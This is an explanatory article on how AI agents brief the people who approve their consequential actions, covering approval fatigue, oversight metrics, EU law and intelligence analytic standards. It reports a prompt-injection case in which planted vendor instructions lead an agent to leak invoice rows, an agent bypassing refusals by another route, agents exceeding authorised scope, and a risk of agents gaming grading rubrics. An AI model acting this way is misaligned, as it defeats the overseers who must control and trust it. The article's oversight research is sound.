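# How AI Agents Should Brief the People Who Approve Their Consequential Decisions

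## What an agent asks for when it asks for approval

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. Whereas a chatbot returns text and the reader decides what to do next, an agent searches the inbox, edits the file, runs the command or sends the message itself. People usually give it a goal without specifying the steps, which is most of what makes it useful but also means that nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release cannot cover every failure, and that somebody has to judge the agent's actions while it is working.

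An agent usually stops before certain actions and hands the decision to a person. Such a stop is an escalation, and the person who must approve, refuse or change the proposal is the overseer. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs through coding agents, with a typical set of approval rules. The agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project folders without approval. It must always ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could alter its own permissions.

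An agent may stop for approval because an action is high-stakes or irreversible, or because it is unsure what the user meant and might spend a lot of effort on the wrong job, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out. Developers can settle some of these cases in advance. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The prototype always asks the user before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. For actions labelled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

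*DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 test situations for agents, distinguishes requests for permission from requests for information. "May I permanently delete this file?" is a request for permission, while "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" is a request for information. Supplying a fact is comparatively easy, but to give permission sensibly, the overseer has to judge the action itself.

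### The forms a request takes

Take an invented case. A company has a database table of old customer records, and an agent asks to delete it tonight. If the deletion succeeds, the company saves $20,000. If it destroys a record that somebody turns out to need, the company loses $300,000. The agent puts the chance of that loss at 8%. There is a backup, which the company last tested four months ago. The overseer sees this:

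> Delete table customers_old? Allow / Deny

This is a permission prompt, the shortest form of escalation: one pending action with buttons to allow or deny it. The prompt is accurate but leaves out every figure that bears on the decision. The overseer has only the table's name to judge by, and its ending, "old", if anything suggests that nobody will miss the table. On the agent's own estimate, the deletion brings in 0.92 × $20,000 = $18,400 on average and costs 0.08 × $300,000 = $24,000, a net loss of $5,600. It would break even if the chance of losing a needed record were 6.25% rather than 8%. An overseer who saw these numbers would refuse, or at least have someone test the backup first.

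Some requests for approval are longer than a one-line prompt. The Magentic-UI prototype shows the user a list of planned steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit before work begins. The agent can ask a clarifying question partway through, and at the end the user can trace its actions to verify the answer. A request can also be a written briefing. In the broad sense, a briefing is everything the overseer sees in order to decide, so even a one-line prompt is a briefing, though a very poor one. Other professions have thought harder about written briefings. US intelligence agencies, for example, have Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets rules for how analysts write.

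People respond differently to different forms of approval request. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

A plan is no substitute for an approval prompt, because someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). The agent may have a good plan, such as "Remove unused tables", and still name the wrong table in the deletion command. Deny buttons are also ambiguous, since an overseer who presses one may mean not tonight, not until someone has tested the backup, or never delete this table. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools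 let people distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

### Who selects the facts

By the time an agent asks for approval, it has seen the work. It may have read the table, searched the company's code for anything that still uses it, and looked up the date of the last backup test. The overseer has probably been doing something else, and most of what they know about the request comes from the agent. The agent therefore chooses most of the facts the overseer will use to judge its proposal.

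This can go wrong without any deceit. An agent might omit the age of the backup test because nothing in its instructions marks that as relevant. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case. An agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and the user has told it that the outside auditor may receive only the totals. Partway through, instructions that an attacker planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file is forbidden because of the raw rows in it, but the agent copied them several steps earlier, and a prompt that shows only the next step cannot reveal that.

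An agent has to select what it shows the overseer, because its reasoning, tool calls and changes of plan pile up faster than a person can review them. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's report can conceal its failures, so the overseer needs a way to check the selection against something the agent did not write. The obvious candidate is the action log, in which the surrounding software records the agent's tool calls. The agent's own account of what it did can differ from this log.

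### Judgment and rubber-stamping

To really judge a request, an overseer needs the authority to refuse it, enough time to examine it, and enough understanding to see anything wrong with it. The overseer's answers must also differ between good requests and bad ones.

An approver needs more than a Deny button to have authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) requires that the checkpoint come before the consequence and that a refusal actually stop the action. It also calls for an "independent basis for judgment", which an overseer who reads only the agent's summary does not have. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue that the capacity to intervene depends on understanding enough to recognise that action is needed and having enough control to take it. They write that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility without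 the power to prevent harm.

Oversight can fail for lack of time even when the overseer has full authority. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases from armed conflict in which officers approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly checked a demographic characteristic of the target and did not examine how the system had classified the target.

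An overseer is rubber-stamping a request if they would have approved it even if it had been bad. A single approval can't show whether this is so, however long it took. Someone who allows the deletion in two seconds may already know that table well, and someone who deliberates for ten minutes may still approve whatever arrives. A high approval rate can't show it either, since most requests may be harmless. Finding out requires comparing the overseer's answers to good requests with their answers to bad ones.

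### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law deals mostly with the conditions for judgment. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* their design must allow people to oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to the job must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
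- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt.

The article covers both authority and understanding, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what a request for approval should contain. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) fills part of this gap for agents that take irreversible actions. They need confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, a way to undo actions where feasible, and limits on automation that the organisation using the agent can adjust. The paper also cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. *Automation bias in the AI Act*,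 another legal critique, finds that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, moved its start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. An agent that clears out a company's old tables would probably not fall under either annex.

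### Measuring an overseer's decisions

Article 14 provides no test of whether an overseer's answers are good. Experiments can test this because the experimenter knows which requests are bad, meaning that the overseer should refuse them on the facts available at the time. On the agent's figures, the deletion in the invented case is a bad request even though it would turn out fine 92 times in 100.

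Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces and gave each volunteer twelve requests, six that should be approved and six that should be refused. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of the 120 requests they should have refused, an unsafe approval rate of 55.0%. They approved 110 of the 120 requests they should have approved, a legitimate approval rate of 91.7%.

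Neither the unsafe approval rate nor the legitimate approval rate means much alone. An overseer who refuses every request is useless but has a perfect unsafe approval rate of zero, and one who approves every request has a perfect legitimate approval rate. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because if one request in a hundred is bad, an overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time.

Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines the two. It comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise:

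d′ = z(share of bad requests refused) − z(share of good requests refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. With the conventional prompt, the volunteers refused 45.0% of bad requests and 8.3% of good ones. The z values are −0.13 and −1.38, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.26. Anyone who refuses the same share of good and bad requests scores zero, whatever that share is, and this includes someone who approves everything and someone who decides by tossing a coin.

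d′ is useful for comparing two interfaces. The most successful of the four, which connected the pending action to the earlier steps behind it, had an unsafe approval rate of 24.2% and a legitimate approval rate of 85.8%. Both rates fell, so the volunteers might have seen the danger better or might just have become more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, separates these possibilities. It uses d′ to measure how different flawed work seems from sound work, and the criterion, c, for the level of suspicion above which the overseer refuses. The criterion is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and a lower c means the overseer is readier to refuse. From the counts in the experiment, d′ rises from 1.26 to 1.77 and c drops from about 0.75 to 0.19, so the volunteers saw the danger better and also became more suspicious. These are rough figures, pooled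 over 20 people per interface.

Small experiments often produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is to add one half to the count of refusals and one to the number of requests. Ten refusals out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%.

The same work gives a formula for where the line ought to be. The overseer should refuse once the evidence is β* times as likely to come from a bad request as from a good one, where

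β* = (share of good requests ÷ share of bad requests) × (cost of refusing a good one ÷ cost of approving a bad one)

The cost of each mistake is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. Suppose one request in twenty is bad. If approving a bad request costs the same as refusing a good one, β* is 19, and the overseer should approve unless the evidence of trouble is strong. If approving a bad request costs fifteen times as much, as in the deletion case ($300,000 against $20,000), β* falls to about 1.3, and the overseer should refuse on even a slight suspicion. A bare prompt gives neither the odds that the request is bad nor the cost of each mistake, so the overseer has no basis for choosing a threshold.

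Probabilities need a separate measure, the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over cases, so lower is better. If the agent says there is an 8% chance that a deletion will remove a needed record, its score is 0.08² = 0.0064 if no needed record is lost and 0.92² = 0.8464 if one is. One deletion provides almost no evidence about the agent's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. But if losses happen 20% of the time, then over many deletions an agent that always says 8% will average about 0.174, and one that always says 20% will average 0.160.

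Hossain and colleagues also computed a Brier score for the volunteers' confidence in their own decisions. The score was better with the best interface (0.143) than with the conventional prompt (0.210), but much of the difference reflects more correct decisions rather than better self-knowledge. Volunteers with the conventional prompt decided correctly 68.3% of the time, and a person who declared 68.3% confidence in every decision would have scored 0.217.

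## When to ask, and how repeated requests wear out attention

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were bad, and each volunteer answered only twelve. A developer working with a coding agent may answer hundreds in a day, nearly all of them harmless, and after enough harmless prompts people stop reading them. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation, and writers on AI agents usually call it approval fatigue.

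### How attention wears out

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because these are self-reports. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said "I stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

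Requests also interrupt other work. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds cancels out the speed that makes an agent worth using. Another said that when they have three hours to deliver something, they read nothing, test the result and ship it.

In the survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when the request is unexpected. This extra care only helps if the prompt makes the danger visible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to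 avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users in June 2026 had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules covered general-purpose interpreters such as Python, so in practice they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers against treating a long run of approvals as a preference, because the user may only have been tired or in a hurry.

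Bad requests are rare, which makes all this worse. An overseer who approves everything may go weeks without any sign that reading the requests would have helped. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. When a system is reliable, its user watches the work instead of doing it. The user loses track of what is going on and, with less practice, loses some skill. Catching a rare failure then requires the same knowledge and skill that have faded.

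The claim about attention has better support than the claim about skill, since some of the evidence for lost skill comes from people who used AI to write essays, which differs from approving an agent's actions. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to follow a plan of many steps as it runs. That makes the job harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. Their reply to people who think better explanations will solve the problem seems stronger to me, because a tired overseer has to read those explanations too.

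### The test with 1,053 testers

The largest measurement of how people answer permission prompts is one Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, checks actions in place of the user. Before the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed.

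The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, about 5%. People clicking through prompts would therefore have added very little protection beyond the classifier.

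The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when to show it, and testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Habituation also can't be the whole explanation, because most testers approved the command even early on.

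The study has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have been more careless than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that teams and enterprises using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The test also included only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

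If the testers refused harmless prompts about 3% of the time, as ordinary Claude Code users do, their d′ would be roughly 0.78 and their criterion roughly 1.49, compared with 1.26 and 0.75 for the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that the testers were worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones (lower d′) and much more willing to approve (higher criterion), as one would expect of people who had seen only harmless requests.

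Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. On his blog, *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval does not make people safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists instructions planted by attackers.

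### Prompts, plans and fewer questions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that the form of a request affects whether users object. A plan usually arrives before the work begins, whereas a permission prompt interrupts something else and often shows only a command. If this explains the difference, an agent could get its overseer to think more by asking fewer, larger questions.

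The figures don't prove it, because nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were bad. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different software library or a different order of steps. A plan also gives users more decisions to object to. If they objected to each step of a 16-step plan independently 3% of the time, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans, even if they read each step no more carefully than a prompt. A proper test would put the same bad action in both a plan and a prompt, and count how many good requests people refused.

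There is also evidence that reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself improve decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. For a second group, a model approved the harmless-looking actions, leaving ten prompts, seven of them for the excessive actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so seeing a much higher share of bad requests did not make them more alert.

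A third group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group still allowed 133 of the 199 excessive actions it was asked about, and it blocked only about 40% of excessive actions overall. Eighteen actions are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence about fatigue. Some of the approvals it counted as wrong are also debatable. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind.

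### What a request is worth

A request for approval costs the overseer time and attention. It is worth making if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is bad, h is the chance that the overseer catches a bad action, L is the loss if a bad action goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose that p is 0.1%, L is $50,000 and c is $4, or about two and a half minutes of someone's time at $100 an hour. The people who approved every action in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each prompt, so most of the $4 covers the time needed to get back into the interrupted work. At the testers' early catch rate of 17%, the request is worth 0.001 × 0.17 × $50,000 = $8.50, so the agent should ask. The request breaks even at a catch rate of 8%, so the agent should no longer ask at the testers' later rate of 5%, when the request is worth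 $2.50.

The rule evaluates each request separately, but a request may also lower h for later ones. Suppose an agent sends fifty routine prompts and then one serious request, with a 10% chance of a $50,000 loss. If the routine prompts reduce the catch rate from 17% to 5%, the value of the serious request falls from $850 to $250. That $600 drop is $12 per routine prompt, three times the prompt's direct cost.

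*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) presents a fuller mathematical model of the same choice. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees it. Both can share a reward that penalises safety violations, asking and overseeing. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask, and the human to oversee, only near the lava. In this model, though, the quality of the human's corrections does not depend on how often the agent has asked.

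The simple rule also leaves out wrongful refusals. Suppose the overseer refuses 3% of good requests and each such refusal wastes $100 of work. That reduces the value of asking by about $3. The early request is still worth $5.50, but the late one is worth about minus 50 cents, so it would do harm even if it took none of the overseer's attention. A refusal also doesn't always prevent the loss. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The hardest quantity to estimate may be p, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not suspect that anything is wrong.

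### Asking for permission and asking for a fact

Questions of fact usually pass this test easily. If an agent can't tell which of two files the user means, a guess is wrong half the time, and the user almost certainly knows the answer. Even if a wrong guess wastes only $20 of work, asking saves about $10 on average. A request for permission is worth less than it looks when the overseer is unlikely to notice a problem.

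*DelegationBench* tests whether models can tell these situations apart. Ten models each saw a proposed action and chose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. When the action was irreversible, the share of cases in which models chose to act fell by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

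The models asked much less often when they had to do the work themselves, and all ten showed a drop. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but it asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the same scenarios when it carried them out with tools. The cause is unclear because the test with tools also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. Still, a developer can't assume that an agent will stop in practice wherever it says it would.

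In the benchmark, models were also less likely to act on a go-ahead when they had asked for something other than simple permission. Every question received the same fixed reply telling the model to proceed. Models then acted in 117 of 120 cases after simple permission questions, 75% of the time after questions that combined permission with a request for information, and only a third of the time after questions about timing. An agent should therefore split a question like "May I delete this table, and should I wait until Friday?" into two.

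When a written policy determined the right response, the three models tested on this part chose correctly in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Cases without such a policy are harder even for people. Three computer science students who labelled the scenarios agreed only moderately on which response was right.

### Which decisions still need a person

If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6%, there is a good case for letting the classifier make routine decisions. In the worked example, that catch rate would cut p from 0.1% to 0.011%. The testers caught only about 5% of what the classifier missed, so also asking a person would be worth about 28 cents, far less than the $4 it costs. With a possible loss of $5 million, the same request would be worth about $28, so the agent should still ask.

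Automatic checks do much worse when an action's danger depends on what the user meant. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as clearing out old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. The usual reason was that nobody had stated the limit. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

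The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the agent's limits, for example that it could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular user and project. The checkers then missed between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. These sentences came from the answer key, so they were probably more complete than what a busy user would write. Even so, no checker can supply limits that the user hasn't stated anywhere, and a person who states them once may prevent more harm than one who answers fifty prompts.

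Anthropic's August announcement advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves rather than leave everything to the classifier. One reason, given in the March engineering post, is that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. It usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, someone who had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

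Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey of practitioners, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. The interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action, and the researchers suggest that prompts include this information.

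Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes makes little sense if people review them the way its testers did. Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to make reviews more effective. Agents could act without approval within clear limits and group related actions into a single review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate overseers between tasks, and plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and overseers of AI agents may respond differently.

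In the invented case of the old customer table, refusing the deletion saves $5,600 on average. Asking is worth $952 if the overseer has a 17% chance of refusing and $280 if the chance is 5%, so the agent should ask in either case. If a better briefing raised the chance of refusal to 60%, asking would be worth $3,360.

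## What the intelligence agencies' writing standards require

Like an AI agent, a US intelligence analyst briefs people who have to make decisions without having gathered the evidence themselves. Analysts have worked under common written standards since 2007, largely because of two failures. The agencies did not foresee the September 11 attacks, and in October 2002 they wrongly reported that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required the agencies to adopt standards for analysis and to have an ombudsman who would protect the integrity of that analysis (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, *Better Together*, 2019).

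The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, set out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), has a few later amendments. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. Analysis must also follow nine "tradecraft" standards, which mostly concern how a report presents its evidence and reasoning. Every agency must train its analysts in the standards each year and regularly grade its reports against them.

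### The nine standards applied to an agent's request

The directive first requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are, including how old and complete the information is, what might bias it, and whether somebody may be trying to deceive them. An agent that wants to delete the old customer table would have to explain how it knows that nobody needs it. A search of the company's code, for example, would miss a colleague who opens the table by hand. The agent would also have to mention that the last backup test was four months ago. Deception is a concern for agents because they read so much text from strangers. In the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues describe, the user would have learned from a proper account of sources that a vendor's note had prompted the change to report.csv.

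The second standard covers uncertainty. Analysts must give the likelihood of an event, explain why they are unsure and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their estimate. They choose their words from a seven-step scale of probability, and they may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. An agent that followed this standard and put the chance of losing a needed record at 8% would have to explain where that figure came from and what would change it, such as a successful test of the backup.

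Third, analysts must separate information from assumptions and judgments. "No program in the company's code reads this table" is information, "nobody opens it by hand" is an assumption, and "it is safe to delete" is a judgment. An agent that writes "the table is unused" mixes the information with the assumption, and may lead the overseer to conclude that the table is safe to delete. Analysts must explicitly state any linchpin assumption, meaning one whose failure would overturn the conclusion, and explain what follows if it is wrong.

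The fourth standard, analysis of alternatives, covers other explanations of the evidence and other possible outcomes. According to the directive, it matters most when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would have large effects. An 8% chance of losing $300,000 fits that description. The agent may think the table shows no activity because nobody needs it, but the finance team might open it once a year for the audit.

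The fifth standard also requires reports to be relevant to the reader and to address the implications of what they describe. The prompt "Delete table customers_old?" falls well short of this because it omits both the saving and the possible loss.

Under the sixth standard, a report must argue clearly and logically, put its main message at the start and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. Following this standard would change the agent's request. By the agent's own figures, deleting the table loses $5,600 on average, so its report would have to open with a reason not to delete the table tonight.

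The seventh standard requires analysts to explain how their judgments differ from earlier ones. If the agent said on Monday that the table was still in use, it should explain on Thursday why it now thinks otherwise. Analysts can skip this in recurring reports when nothing has changed, which would suit an agent that asks similar questions all day. Analysts must also tell readers about significant disagreements, such as those between two agencies. An agent should likewise pass on any objection from a second model, such as the classifier in Claude Code.

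The eighth standard is accuracy. Analysts may not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and their judgments must be precise enough for someone to check later. "There is an 8% chance that someone will need a deleted record within a year" can be scored against what happens, using a Brier score, while "This could cause problems" is so vague that it can hardly turn out to be false.

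Finally, analysts should use graphics where they work better than text. An AI agent might show a diagram of the programs that read a database table, or the old and new versions of a file side by side.

A request that followed most of these standards might look like this:

> I propose testing the backup of customers_old before deciding whether to delete the table. Deleting it tonight would save $20,000 but carries an 8% chance of a $300,000 loss, so on average it would cost more than it saves. I know that no program in the company's code reads the table and that the last backup test was four months ago. I am assuming that nobody opens the table by hand. If the finance team needs it for the yearly audit, the risk is higher than 8%. This proposal changes Monday's plan, which was to delete the table without a test.

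### How an overseer differs from a policymaker

Intelligence analysts do not recommend policy, and ICD 203 forbids them to let a preference for a policy influence their judgments. An agent that asks for permission is recommending something, and it often can't finish its task unless the overseer agrees. It could still follow a weaker form of the rule by giving the same 8% estimate whether or not it recommends deleting the table.

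The intelligence agencies also have safeguards beyond the analyst's self-restraint. Policy officials work outside the agencies, reviewers grade the reports, and an ombudsman hears complaints. An agent that both proposes an action and briefs the overseer on it lacks this separation, unless the developer has a second model write or check the briefing.

None of the nine standards covers comparing courses of action, because analysts leave the choice of action to others. The fourth standard covers alternative explanations and outcomes, but an overseer also needs to know the other options, such as renaming the table for a month to see whether anyone complains. A developer who copied the nine standards would also have no explicit rule about whether the overseer can undo the action or what the agent has already done.

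Policymakers also have other sources of information. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, points out that they can now buy commercial satellite imagery and AI-based analysis, and that the agencies supply a shrinking share of what they read. A policymaker who doubts a report can often check it against another source. An overseer may have only the agent's account, and a description of sources is less useful when the reader can't check it. The request should therefore link to the evidence itself, such as the code search results and the backup system's own record of its last test.

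An overseer may also have only a minute to read a request, whereas many of the reports analysts write are long. The directive partly allows for this, since analysts are to fit the standards to the report's purpose, deadline and readers, but it doesn't specify which standards to relax first. The sample request above has about 90 words and takes less than half a minute to read, which costs at most 83 cents of the overseer's time at $100 an hour. That is little for a decision with $300,000 at stake. But fifty routine requests of the same length would take up to 25 minutes to read, so this kind of briefing only makes sense for the few requests with enough at stake.

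The standards also lack an explicit step for checking at the outset whether the available information can answer the question, and agents need one. If the table's access records go back only a month, they can't show whether somebody uses the table once a year. An agent that still puts the risk at 8% implies that it knows more than it does. It would do better to report that it can't yet estimate the risk.

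### How consistently people apply the standards

To grade its agent's requests against the nine standards, a company would need graders who agree with one another. Marcoci and colleagues tested whether raters would agree, using 15 people who had experience marking essays and held or were studying for postgraduate degrees in the humanities. The raters first had two hours of training, in which they compared their scores on practice reports and settled their differences. They then scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, using a lightly edited version of ODNI's own rating scale. The researchers left out the standard on changes in judgment because there were no earlier reports to compare with.

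They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. A single rater's total scores had a reliability of 0.366, which counts as poor. Averaging the scores of several raters helped:

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.897 |

Dropping the graphics standard helped almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Without it, three raters reached 0.759. A developer who has to shorten the list could reasonably drop graphics first, at least for grading.

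Several raters described the exercise as box-ticking. One felt the scale rewarded reports for "just putting headings and separating information", even when they did it badly. Another said a report could score very well without answering the question. A third found that a report that gave a probability with no explanation got a "fair", while one that explained its probability wrongly lost marks.

These complaints matter for agents because developers may train models on such scores. An agent trained this way could learn to write tidy headings and leave out explanations that might lower its score. The sample request above also has headings, and they would look just as tidy if the statements under them were false.

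The accuracy standard has a similar problem. Raters score a report's accuracy by whether its judgments are unclear, conditional or unconditional, which they can decide without knowing whether the judgments are true. Accuracy scores also correlated only weakly with scores on the other standards (0.19). A grader of agent requests would do better to compare the stated probabilities with what happened.

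The raters were new to intelligence work, and the problems were simpler than real ones because each came with all the information needed to solve it. Experienced reviewers might agree more, but real reports would be harder to grade. Marcoci and colleagues recommend using at least three raters. If a company has models grade its agent's requests, three copies of the same model would probably not be enough, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Even if raters agreed perfectly, that would not show that the standards lead to better decisions.

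### The scorecard for AI systems

In 2019, a US government programme that brings together officials and private-sector experts turned the nine standards into a checklist for AI systems, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) explains how a user or developer scores a system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard. A program that summarises documents would score well on separating information from judgment if its summaries linked to the original reports. It would score poorly on alternatives if it never offered a second summary, even when the data were limited. The paper applies the scorecard to three programs, but only as notional examples, so it provides no evidence that high-scoring systems help their users.

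*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from two experiments. The researchers built a full and a basic version of each of two AI tools, designing the full versions to score well on MAST and the basic ones to score badly.

In the larger experiment, 146 airport security officers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each officer made a first judgment, then saw the tool's answer. The full version also showed how confident the tool was, checked whether the identity document had expired, and offered a page of details about its data and methods. The tool was right only about 56% of the time on the difficult pairs, so officers needed to be careful.

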